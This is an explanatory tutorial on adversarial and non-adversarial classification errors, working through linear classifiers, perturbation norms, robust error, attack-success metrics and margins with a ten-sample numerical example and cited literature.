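# Non-adversarial and adversarial classification errors, and how a gradient-based attack moves samples across a decision boundary

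## Linear classifiers, decision boundaries and bounded perturbations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example emails into spam and legitimate mail, or pictures of handwritten digits into the ten numerals. Its builders usually fit it to examples whose correct class they know, then count its mistakes on new ones. Most classifiers make some mistakes on unaltered inputs, such as classifying a sloppy 3 as a 7. These are non-adversarial errors, which many papers call "natural errors". If the classifier gets an input right but gets it wrong after someone alters it slightly, the mistake is an adversarial error, which many papers call a "boundary error". The altered input is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls producing one an evasion attack and distinguishes it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

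Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the study of adversarial classification errors to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Many came to think that more complicated, nonlinear classifiers might resist such tricks, but in 2013 two groups independently showed that these could be fooled too. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later, studied how malware could evade a detector and computed the necessary changes from the detector's own formula. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, and looked for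 the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see objects or backgrounds change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible. Two of the digit-reading networks misclassified only about 1.5 and 1.6 per cent of ordinary test images, yet small computed changes to the training images reduced their accuracy on the altered training images to zero.

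A classifier can do very well on ordinary data and very badly on nearly identical data. How this happens is easiest to see with a linear classifier, where everything can be worked out by hand.

### The score and the decision boundary

A classifier receives a list of numbers, called features. For an image, these may be the brightness values of the pixels; for an email, they may be counts of particular words. Images in MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels and therefore 784 features. We write the list of features as x. A sample is x together with its correct label y, which is either +1 or −1 when there are two classes. The choice of which class is +1 is arbitrary; Biggio and colleagues use +1 for malicious files.

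A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, adds up the products and then adds one more constant, b:

f(x) = w·x + b = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b

The result is the score, and its sign gives the predicted class. In a spam filter where +1 means spam, each occurrence of a word with a large positive weight raises the score, and each occurrence of a word with a negative weight lowers it. This is why early attacks on spam filters took so little effort. Spammers disguised the words that raised the score most, or added words typical of legitimate mail.

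The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of exactly zero. For a linear classifier, it is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define the boundary this way for any score function, including a neural network's, so the definition also covers curved boundaries. With more than two classes, a classifier typically computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The boundary between two neighbouring classes is where their scores are equal and no other class scores higher.

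Since y is +1 or −1, the classifier is correct when y·f(x) is positive, because the score then has the same sign as the label, and wrong when y·f(x) is negative. Zhang and colleagues also count a score of exactly zero as an error, whatever the label. This convention seldom matters for ordinary data, but it is useful for attacks because an attacker succeeds by moving a sample exactly onto the boundary.

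Take a rule with two features, with weights that keep the arithmetic easy:

f(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 10

The classifier's decision boundary is the line 3x1 + 4x2 = 10, which passes through (0, 2.5) and (2, 1). The score is positive above and to the right of the line and negative below and to the left. Here are ten samples, five from each class.

| Sample | Features (x1, x2) | Label y | Score f(x) | Prediction |
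|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | +1 | 10 | +1 |
| B | (2, 2) | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| C | (3, 1) | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| D | (1, 2) | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| E | (1, 1) | +1 | −3 | −1 (wrong) |
| F | (0, 0) | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| G | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −6.5 | −1 |
| H | (0, 2) | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| I | (2, 0) | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| J | (2, 1.5) | −1 | 2 | +1 (wrong) |

The rule classifies eight samples correctly. It misclassifies E, which belongs to the positive class but lies below the line, and J, which belongs to the negative class but lies above it. Neither has been perturbed, so both are non-adversarial errors. The other eight are not equally safe from attack, since A has a score of 10 and D has a score of only 1.

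### The loss and its two gradients

Counting errors works well for judging a rule but is little help in improving it. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.01 leaves all ten predictions the same, so the error count doesn't show whether the change was a good one. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the rule with the fewest errors is also NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. In practice people minimise a smooth substitute, called a loss, which is small when the score is firmly on the correct side and large when it is firmly on the wrong one.

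The usual substitute for a linear classifier comes from logistic regression, a model that turns the score into a probability. Jamieson (2018), in lecture slides from the University of Washington, covers both labels with one formula. With the constant b written into the score, it reads

P(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

A score of zero gives each label a probability of one half. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which works out as

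L = log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

For sample A the loss is about 0.00005, so nearly nothing. D is correct but close to the line, and the model gives its label a probability of 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. The two misclassified samples have by far the largest losses, 3.05 for E and 2.13 for J. (These figures use natural logarithms. Zhang and colleagues use base 2, which makes the loss exactly 1 on the boundary and otherwise only rescales it.)

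Unlike the error count, the loss responds to every small change, and its gradient describes how. A gradient is a list of rates, one for each variable, which give how fast a quantity rises or falls as that variable increases a little. The loss depends on two sets of variables, the weights and the features, and so it has two gradients that are easy to confuse. Let p stand for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Then

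- the gradient with respect to the weights is −y·p·x, and
- the gradient with respect to the input is −y·p·w.

Training keeps the samples fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and b to shift them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the trained weights and b unchanged and instead uses the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction to shift one sample's features to raise the loss.

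For D, p is 0.27. The gradient with respect to the weights is −0.27 × (1, 2), or about (−0.27, −0.54), and it depends on where D lies. The gradient with respect to the input is −0.27 × (3, 4), or about (−0.81, −1.08). Both components of the input gradient are negative, so a small increase in either feature lowers the loss on D, and an attacker would decrease both features to raise it. Changing the second feature affects the loss more because its weight is larger.

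The input gradient of the loss is always parallel to w. Its length varies with p and its sign with the label. Biggio and colleagues point out that the input gradient of a linear score is w itself at every point. In their experiment on PDF files, the features were counts of keywords in the file's structure, and the attack could add keywords but not remove any, since removing content tends to corrupt the file. Because the score's gradient is constant, the attack on a linear detector kept adding the keyword with the greatest weight until its count reached a ceiling, then moved to the next. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless files.

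An attacker has to know w to do this. NIST calls attacks with full knowledge of the system white-box attacks and says they rest on very strong assumptions; people study them because they show the worst case. Against the PDF detectors, however, the attack succeeded only slightly less often when Biggio and colleagues withheld the real detector's weights and let the attacker train a substitute on just 100 samples.

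### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each feature, that turns an input x into x + δ. Without a limit on δ, the notion of an adversarial error would be meaningless, because an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7 and claim success when the classifier labeled it a 7. Biggio and Roli call the largest amount of perturbation allowed the attack strength, which is usually written ε.

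To say that a perturbation is no larger than ε, one needs a way to measure it, and the two most common measures are these norms:

- the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, regardless of sign.

If δ = (0.3, −0.4), its ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.4.

If sample D lies at (1, 2) and ε is 0.5, the ℓ2 norm allows the attacker to move D anywhere within a disc of radius 0.5 around it. The ℓ∞ norm allows each feature to change by up to 0.5, so the attacker may move D anywhere within a square that spans 0.5 to 1.5 on the first feature and 1.5 to 2.5 on the second. The disc fits inside the square and touches it at the middle of each side, so only the ℓ∞ norm allows D to reach the corners. Moving D to the corner (0.5, 1.5), for example, changes each feature by 0.5, but the straight-line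 distance is about 0.71, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit. The disc or the square crosses the decision boundary only if the sample lies close enough to it.

This gap between the norms grows with the number of features. With d features, a corner of the box is √d times ε from its centre, or 28 times ε for an MNIST image. A claim that a classifier withstands attacks of strength 0.1 is therefore of very little use unless the norm is known.

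The choice of norm usually depends on what the attacker can do or what an observer would notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue for ℓ∞ based on how digital images are stored. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation that stays below that level in every pixel. Biggio and colleagues used the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all features, because for PDF files this sum is the number of keywords the attacker has to insert.

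Szegedy and colleagues minimised the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation and reported it divided by 28, which gives a typical change per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The two networks with test errors near 1.6 and 1.5 per cent needed average changes of 0.058 and 0.065 before every training image was misclassified. A linear classifier in the same experiment, with a test error of 7.4 per cent, needed 0.062, so by this measure it was about as fragile as the networks. Two other linear classifiers, trained with heavier penalties on large weights, needed 0.1 and 0.14, but they misclassified 9.4 and 20 per cent of the unperturbed test images.

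Real applications often restrict the attacker further. Pixel values have to stay between the darkest and the brightest, and the PDF attacker can only add to the file. The ten-point example has no such restrictions, so the attacker can move a sample to any point in the disc or the square.

For a given norm and ε, an adversarial error is a sample with y·f(x) > 0 for which some perturbation δ of size at most ε gives y·f(x + δ) ≤ 0. When ε = 0, there are no adversarial errors. E and J are misclassified without any perturbation, so they are not adversarial errors whatever the value of ε. They still count towards the robust error, which is the sum of the non-adversarial and adversarial errors.

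The definition holds y fixed while x moves, so it assumes that a small perturbation doesn't change the correct label. This is fairly safe for changes that are barely visible, but less safe for larger ones. Biggio and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. In the basic version of the attack, the altered 3 only weakly resembled a 7 when the classifier labeled it as one. They then added a term that steered the attack towards real examples of the other class, and after 500 steps the image looked like a blend of the two digits. The classifier's score can't determine whether "3" is still the correct label for such an image.

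## Non-adversarial errors, adversarial errors and how they add up

To judge a whole classifier at a given attack strength, Zhang and colleagues use the rate of each kind of error, which is the probability that a randomly drawn sample is an error of that kind. This rate is R_nat for non-adversarial errors and R_adv for adversarial errors. The robust error, R_rob, is the probability that some perturbation δ of size at most ε gives y·f(x + δ) ≤ 0, whether or not the classifier got the original sample right.

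On a finite test set, these probabilities become shares of the samples. Zhang and colleagues word the definition of adversarial error slightly differently from the previous section. They count a correctly classified sample x if some input within a distance of ε from it has a score that is zero or opposite in sign to f(x). Since f(x) has the same sign as y for every correctly classified sample, both definitions cover the same samples.

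### The identity and its proof

The three rates satisfy

R_rob = R_nat + R_adv

Zhang and colleagues state this without a proof, but the proof is only a few lines long. It starts with the score of an arbitrary sample before the attack.

If y·f(x) ≤ 0, the sample counts towards R_nat but not R_adv, which requires y·f(x) > 0. It also counts towards R_rob, because δ = 0 is a perturbation of size at most ε and leaves the sample misclassified. So it adds one to each side of the equation.

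Now suppose y·f(x) > 0. The sample doesn't count towards R_nat, and it counts towards both R_adv and R_rob if some δ gives y·f(x + δ) ≤ 0. It therefore adds one to each side if such a δ exists and zero otherwise. Since every sample contributes equally to both sides, the averages over all samples are equal.

The proof does not depend on the form of f or on the norm, so the identity holds for neural networks as well as for linear classifiers. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) splits the errors of decision tree ensembles in the same way. It sets aside the samples that the ensemble already misclassifies and looks for adversarial errors only among the rest.

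A sample's unperturbed score determines which kind of error it can be, so no sample can be both. That score doesn't depend on ε, so R_nat doesn't either. R_adv never falls as ε grows, because a larger ε still allows every perturbation that a smaller one did. R_adv is at most 1 − R_nat, the share of samples classified correctly without perturbation.

The two terms are linked, because correcting a non-adversarial error can turn it into an adversarial one. Every sample within ε of the decision boundary counts towards the robust error, as a non-adversarial error if the classifier gets it wrong and as an adversarial error if the classifier gets it right. If retraining corrects a sample but leaves it within ε of the boundary, R_nat falls, R_adv rises by the same amount and the robust error does not change.

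*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for linear classifiers that show this on a larger scale. The formulas hold for normally distributed features when the number of features and the number of training samples grow together without limit. As the learned weights line up more closely with the weights that generated the labels, while their size stays the same, the non-adversarial error falls and the adversarial error rises, because a better classifier has more correct samples near its boundary for an attacker to flip.

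### Two ways of reporting one attack

The rule 3x1 + 4x2 − 10 misclassifies two of the ten samples, E and J. An attack with ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm flips two more, D and H, whose scores are the closest to zero among the correctly classified samples. Measured over all ten samples, the non-adversarial and adversarial errors are therefore 20 per cent each, and the robust error is 40 per cent.

Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which leaves out the samples that were wrong from the start. Only eight samples were there to flip and the attack flipped two, so its success rate is 25 per cent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the conversion:

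accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − success rate)

Here that is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which matches a robust error of 40 per cent.

*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended image classifiers, uses the success rate because accuracy under attack partly reflects a model's accuracy before the attack. The success rate is a sensible way to compare several attacks on one classifier, but it can be badly misleading for ranking classifiers. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm and 20 gradient steps per image. The networks below use defences by Wong and colleagues, Madry and colleagues, and Ross and Doshi-Velez, along with TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' own training method. The error rates and success rates follow from the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report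 with and without the attack.

| Defence | Non-adversarial error (%) | Adversarial error (%) | Robust error (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 72.93 | 3.53 | 76.46 | 13.0 |
| Madry and colleagues | 12.70 | 40.26 | 52.96 | 46.1 |
| Ross and Doshi-Velez | 4.66 | 95.34 | 100 | 100 |
| TRADES | 15.08 | 28.31 | 43.39 | 33.3 |

Two of the networks cannot be judged from one column alone. The attack had by far its lowest success rate against the network of Wong and colleagues, flipping only 13 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. But that network had classified only 27 per cent correctly before the attack, and under attack it made far more mistakes than TRADES. The other network had the lowest non-adversarial error but got every image wrong under attack.

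The adversarial errors in the table are also minimum figures, because they count only the images that one attack flipped, and a better attack might flip more. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the same TRADES network with a method by Carlini and Wagner, the network lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 28 under the gradient attack. RobustBlack notes that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. One can calculate it for a linear classifier, so the 40 per cent for the ten samples is exact.

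Papers also use the same name for different measures. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), which tests defences for text classifiers, defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the attack's success rate. If one counts success over the initially correct samples, this gives 75 per cent for the ten-point example, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues would report 60. The two definitions agree only when the classifier makes no non-adversarial errors or the attack flips every correct sample.

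*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calculates an attack's success rate differently depending on the attacker's goal. It divides the number of successes by the number of initially correct samples if the attacker wants any wrong answer, and by the number of all samples if the attacker wants one particular wrong class. With only two classes, there is just one wrong class, so both formulas describe the same attack. For the attack on the ten samples, the first formula gives a success rate of 25 per cent and the second gives 40 per cent, because the second also counts E and J as successes, although they were already in the wrong class.

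Their formula for accuracy under attack also applies the attack to every sample, including the misclassified ones, which can raise the measured accuracy. J has a score of 2 and H a score of −2, so they are equally far from the line, and an attack that can push H across can also push J across. If the attack only tries to change the prediction, J ends up on its correct side and the measured accuracy rises from 60 to 70 per cent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this by attacking only correctly classified samples.

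### A perfect classifier that fails under every attack

Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how much the non-adversarial and robust errors can differ. The feature x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on consecutive intervals of length ε. With ε = 0.1, the label is −1 between 0 and 0.1, +1 between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1.

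The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible non-adversarial error for a known distribution. Here it labels each point according to its interval and makes no mistakes on unperturbed data. But every sample lies within 0.1 of an interval with the other label. For example, an attacker can move a sample from 0.03 to 0.13, which changes the classifier's prediction from −1 to +1. An attacker can do this to every sample, so the adversarial error and the robust error are both 1.

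A constant classifier that outputs +1 for every input misclassifies the half of the samples whose label is −1. It has no decision boundary, so no perturbation can change its output. Its adversarial error is therefore 0, and its robust error is 1/2, which is lower than the Bayes classifier's.

No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 in this example. Each sample in a negative interval can be paired with the point exactly 0.1 to its right, which lies in a positive interval. If the classifier outputs +1 at the left point, that point is a non-adversarial error. If it outputs −1 there, an attacker can cause an error by moving the right point onto the left one. Each pair therefore contains at least one error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends this kind of argument to general distributions by matching samples of one class with samples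 of the other that lie within the attacker's reach. The more samples can be matched, the higher the minimum robust error for any classifier.

Dohmatob also warns against confusing the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach with the robust error of the Bayes classifier. The two can differ on much more ordinary data than alternating intervals. For example, if two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same variance on a line, the Bayes classifier puts its boundary halfway between their means. Once ε is larger than half the distance between the means, its robust error exceeds 1/2, which is the robust error of a constant classifier.

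The result depends heavily on how ε compares with the length of the intervals. If the intervals stay at 0.1 and ε is reduced to 0.02, the attacker can flip only samples within 0.02 of one of the nine borders, which make up 9 × 0.04 = 36 per cent of the data. The Bayes classifier's robust error drops to 0.36, and it beats the constant classifier again. The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it doesn't show that they conflict for real images at the attack strengths people study.

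### Three definitions of an adversarial error

In this example, it is somewhat odd to call the Bayes classifier's outputs errors. When an attacker moves a sample from 0.03 to 0.13, the classifier outputs +1, which is the true label at 0.13. That output is wrong only if the correct label is taken to be the one the sample had before it moved.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction with. An attack succeeds under

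- prediction change, if the prediction for the perturbed input differs from the prediction for the original input;
- corrupted instance, if it differs from the true label of the original input;
- error region, if it differs from the true label of the perturbed input.

The robust error of Zhang and colleagues follows the corrupted-instance definition. An adversarial error meets the same condition, but the classifier must also have classified the sample correctly before the attack.

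For a correctly classified sample, the original prediction matches the original label, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions always agree. They can differ only on samples that the model already misclassifies. In the ten-point example with ε = 0.5, the corrupted-instance definition counts D, E, H and J, or 40 per cent. The prediction-change definition counts D, H and J, or 30 per cent. It leaves out E, which lies too far from the line for the attack to change its prediction, but includes J even though the attack corrects it. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) points out that the prediction-change definition, which it traces to Szegedy and colleagues and much of the work that followed, ignores whether the prediction was right before or after the attack.

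The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree as long as no perturbation of size at most ε changes the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity. For all three definitions to agree, the classifier must also be correct on the original samples. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice of definition hardly matters in practice.

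The alternating intervals violate truth proximity as much as possible. The Bayes classifier matches the truth there, so its error-region rate is 0 at every attack strength, while the other two definitions give a rate of 1. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes data for which a classifier can reach a corrupted-instance rate of 0 only if the true label is the same everywhere.

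Diochnos and colleagues found a case where the error-region definition, which can seem the most forgiving, is by far the harshest. Their inputs were lists of 100 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they measured a perturbation by the number of bits it changed. An input was truly positive if all the bits in some fixed subset were 1. The learning algorithm started with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1, and dropped a bit from the rule whenever that bit was 0 in a positive example.

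If the true subset has 20 bits, only about one input in a million is positive. The 7,232 training examples then almost never include a positive one, so the rule stays as it began, classifying practically every input as negative, and is nearly always correct. A typical input has about 50 zeros, and the rule classifies it as positive only if an attacker turns all of them into ones. An attack therefore needs about 50 bit changes on average under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition it needs only about 10, because about 10 of the zeros fall within the true subset. Changing those makes the input truly positive while the rule still classifies it as negative.

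Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a real mistake. They also mention a stricter version, by Suggala and colleagues, in which the new prediction must differ from the true labels of both the original and the perturbed input. Applying either definition requires knowing the true label of the perturbed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition and observes that these labels are usually unavailable. The ten-point table doesn't provide them either, since it gives the true class of only its ten points. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region definition "exact-in-the-ball", and says that constant-in-the-ball is the most widely used.

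## The margin: how far a sample lies from the boundary

Samples D and H flip at ε = 0.5 because they lie close to the line 3x1 + 4x2 = 10. For a linear classifier, the exact distance from a sample to the boundary is the size of its score divided by the size of the weights. How to measure the weights depends on the norm that measures the perturbation:

- in the ℓ2 norm the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖2, where ‖w‖2 is the square root of the sum of the squared weights;
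- in the ℓ∞ norm it is |f(x)| / ‖w‖1, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights.

The example rule has weights 3 and 4, so ‖w‖2 = 5 and ‖w‖1 = 7. D has a score of 1, so it lies 1/5 = 0.2 from the line in the ℓ2 norm and 1/7 ≈ 0.14 from it in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Deriving the distance

A perturbation δ changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount wherever the sample lies:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ

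δ puts the sample on the boundary when it cancels the score, which means w·δ = −f(x). The sample's distance from the boundary is the size of the smallest such δ.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance from a sample to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖1. If no feature changes by more than r, feature i can change the score by at most r|wi|, and all the features together can change it by at most r‖w‖1, so r must be at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖1 to bring the score to zero. Changing every feature by exactly this amount, in whichever direction moves the score toward zero, is enough. For D, the attacker subtracts 1/7 from both features, which lowers the score by 3/7 through the first feature and 4/7 through the second, for a total of 1.

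In the ℓ2 norm, w·δ equals ‖w‖2 times ‖δ‖2 times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. The cosine is never more than 1, so ‖δ‖2 must be at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖2. A perturbation parallel to w reaches this minimum:

δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖2²

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the smallest perturbation that moves a sample to the boundary as the orthogonal projection of the sample onto the boundary. For D, this perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2 and moves D from (1, 2) to (0.88, 1.84), on the boundary.

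Both arguments are special cases of Hölder's inequality:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The p norm measures the perturbation, and the q norm is its dual. The dual norm of w is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause, so dividing the score by it gives the size of the smallest perturbation that can cancel the score. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. Chan (2020), in *ECE595 / STAT598*, a machine learning course at Purdue University, uses the inequality for the ℓ∞ case because the ℓ∞ norm is not differentiable everywhere, so the usual method of setting derivatives to zero doesn't work.

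Conversely, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, which for the weights is the largest absolute value, here 4. The smallest perturbation in the ℓ1 norm changes only the feature with that weight, x2, and D needs a change of 0.25 to reach the boundary.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, state the general result, which they credit to Melachrinoudis (1997). The smallest perturbation in the p norm changes each feature in proportion to |wi|^(q − 1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the changes are proportional to the weights. With p = ∞ the exponent is 0, so all features with a nonzero weight change equally.

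Each of these perturbations is the smallest only in its own norm. Chan calls the ℓ2 direction the fastest, which is true for straight-line distance. Moving D by 1/7 (about 0.143) in both features covers a distance of 0.202, slightly more than the ℓ2 perturbation's 0.2. But the ℓ2 perturbation changes the second feature by 0.16, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15 could make the equal changes but not the ℓ2 perturbation.

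### The rule for flipping a sample

The signed margin of a sample is y·f(x) / ‖w‖q. It is the distance to the boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier gets the sample wrong. The rule is:

An attack of strength ε can flip a correctly classified sample exactly when the sample's signed margin is at most ε.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality. The lowest value that y·f(x + δ) can take for a perturbation δ of size at most ε is y·f(x) − ε‖w‖q. This is zero or negative exactly when y·f(x) / ‖w‖q ≤ ε.

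The rule includes the case where the margin equals ε because a sample on the boundary counts as an error. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use the same convention in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Dbouk and Shanbhag count a perturbed sample as misclassified only if its score has the wrong sign, so their condition for an error is that the margin is strictly less than ε. The difference hardly matters in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply their perturbation by 1.02 to ensure that the sample crosses the boundary. For D, this gives a perturbation of length 0.204 and a final score of −0.02.

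Here are the ten samples again, from the lowest margin to the highest.

| Sample | y·f(x) | ℓ2 margin (divide by 5) | ℓ∞ margin (divide by 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | −3 | −0.60 | −0.43 |
| J | −2 | −0.40 | −0.29 |
| D | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| H | 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| C | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B | 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| I | 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| G | 6.5 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| A | 10 | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| F | 10 | 2.00 | 1.43 |

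C has a margin of 0.6 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.43 in the ℓ∞ norm, so with ε = 0.5 it withstands every ℓ2 attack but not every ℓ∞ attack. Lowering both of its features by 0.5 moves it to (2.5, 0.5), where the score is −0.5.

The negative margins of E and J measure how far they lie on the wrong side of the boundary. A perturbation must have an ℓ2 norm greater than 0.6 to correct E, but only greater than 0.4 to correct J.

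Every ℓ∞ margin in the table is 5/7 of the ℓ2 margin. Changing the norm therefore changes the attack strength at which each sample becomes vulnerable, but not the order. D comes first, followed by H, then C, then B and I together. For any single linear boundary, the order is the same under every norm, because all samples have the same w and the norm only changes the number that divides their scores.

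### Scores and distances

If we double both the weights and b, the example rule becomes 6x1 + 8x2 − 20. Every score and ‖w‖q double, so every margin stays the same. The new rule has the same boundary, makes the same ten predictions and is vulnerable to the same attacks.

Its confidence is different, however. Under the logistic model, the original rule gave D's label a probability of 0.73, and the doubled rule gives it 0.88. If we multiply the original weights and b by 10 instead, D gets a score of 10 and a probability of about 0.99995, the same as A had under the original rule, even though D still lies only 0.2 from the line. Confidence in wrong labels also increases. For E, doubling raises the wrong label's probability from 0.95 to 0.998.

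Some texts use "margin" for y·f(x), the functional margin, and others for the distance to the boundary, the geometric margin. Zhao (2026) calls this distance a normalised margin in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Both margins rank samples in the same order within one linear classifier, but only the distance is comparable between classifiers. A classifier that assigns 99.995 per cent confidence to its prediction for a sample may misclassify it after a much smaller perturbation than one that assigns 90 per cent.

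### More than two classes

With several classes, a linear classifier has one set of weights and one score per class, fk(x) = wk·x + bk. Suppose it correctly assigns a sample to class c. An attacker succeeds if any rival class catches up with c, so there is one boundary to consider for each rival. The distance to the boundary with class k is the lead of c over k divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weights. The margin is the smallest of these distances:

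margin = minimum over k ≠ c of (fc(x) − fk(x)) / ‖wc − wk‖q

A perturbation of this size is enough to make the nearest rival's score equal to c's, and no smaller perturbation can do this for any rival. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the margin geometrically as the distance from the sample to the nearest face of a convex polyhedron, which consists of the inputs that the classifier assigns to class c. With two classes, there is only one rival, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

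Since each rival has its own divisor, changing the norm can shrink some distances more than others. Take three classes with the scores

- f1(x) = 3x1 + 4x2 − 10,
- f2(x) = 0, and
- f3(x) = −2x1 + 4x2 − 8.

The boundary between classes 1 and 2 is the same line as before, and the weight difference (3, 4) has an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ1 norm of 7. Between classes 1 and 3, the weight difference is (5, 0), and both norms are 5. Sample B at (2, 2) and a new sample K at (1, 4) both belong to class 1, which has the highest score for each.

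| Sample | Rival | Lead of class 1 | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | class 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| B | class 3 | 8 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| K | class 2 | 9 | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| K | class 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the ℓ2 norm, K has a margin of 0.6 and B has 0.8, so K is more vulnerable. In the ℓ∞ norm, K still has 0.6 but B has only 0.57, so B flips first. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full amount at once. This helps against B, whose nearest boundary depends on both features, but not against K, whose nearest boundary depends only on x1.

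The nearest other class can also change with the norm, and it need not be the class with the second-highest score. Suppose class 1 leads class 2 by 4.5 and class 3 by 4 on a sample. In the ℓ2 norm, the boundary with class 3 is nearer, at a distance of 0.8 compared with 0.9 for class 2, but in the ℓ∞ norm the boundary with class 2 is nearer, at 0.64 compared with 0.8 for class 3.

This assumes that the attacker accepts any wrong class. Chan also treats the targeted attack, in which one chosen class must have a score at least as high as all the others. The pairwise distance is then only a lower bound on how far the sample must move. For example, K lies 1.80 from the boundary between classes 1 and 2 in the ℓ2 norm, but the nearest point on that boundary is (−0.08, 2.56), where class 3 has the highest score. To get K into class 2, the attacker has to move it to (0.4, 2.2), where all three scores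 are equal, a distance of 1.90.

Finding the minimum takes one division per rival, which adds up when there are many classes and an attack repeats the calculation at every step. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked neural networks that sort images into 100 classes, using a linear approximation of each network. Checking only four rivals instead of all 99 made their evaluation more than 14 times faster, and they report no loss of accuracy.

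### The smallest margin and the average margin

People summarise a dataset's margins using either the smallest margin or the average. A basic support vector machine chooses the boundary that maximises the distance to the nearest training sample. Fawzi and colleagues instead measure robustness by the average distance to the boundary over all samples.

An attack weaker than the smallest margin can't flip any sample. Among the eight samples that the example rule classifies correctly, the smallest margin is D's 0.2. But the basic support vector machine has no solution for all ten samples, because J lies in the middle of the positive samples, so no line can separate the classes. The smallest margin also depends on a single sample, so we can't tell from it whether D is an exception or many other samples have margins only slightly larger.

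The average uses every sample but gives no such guarantee. Moving A ten units farther from the line would raise the average ℓ2 distance of the ten samples from 0.91 to 1.91, but the other nine would be as easy to flip as before.

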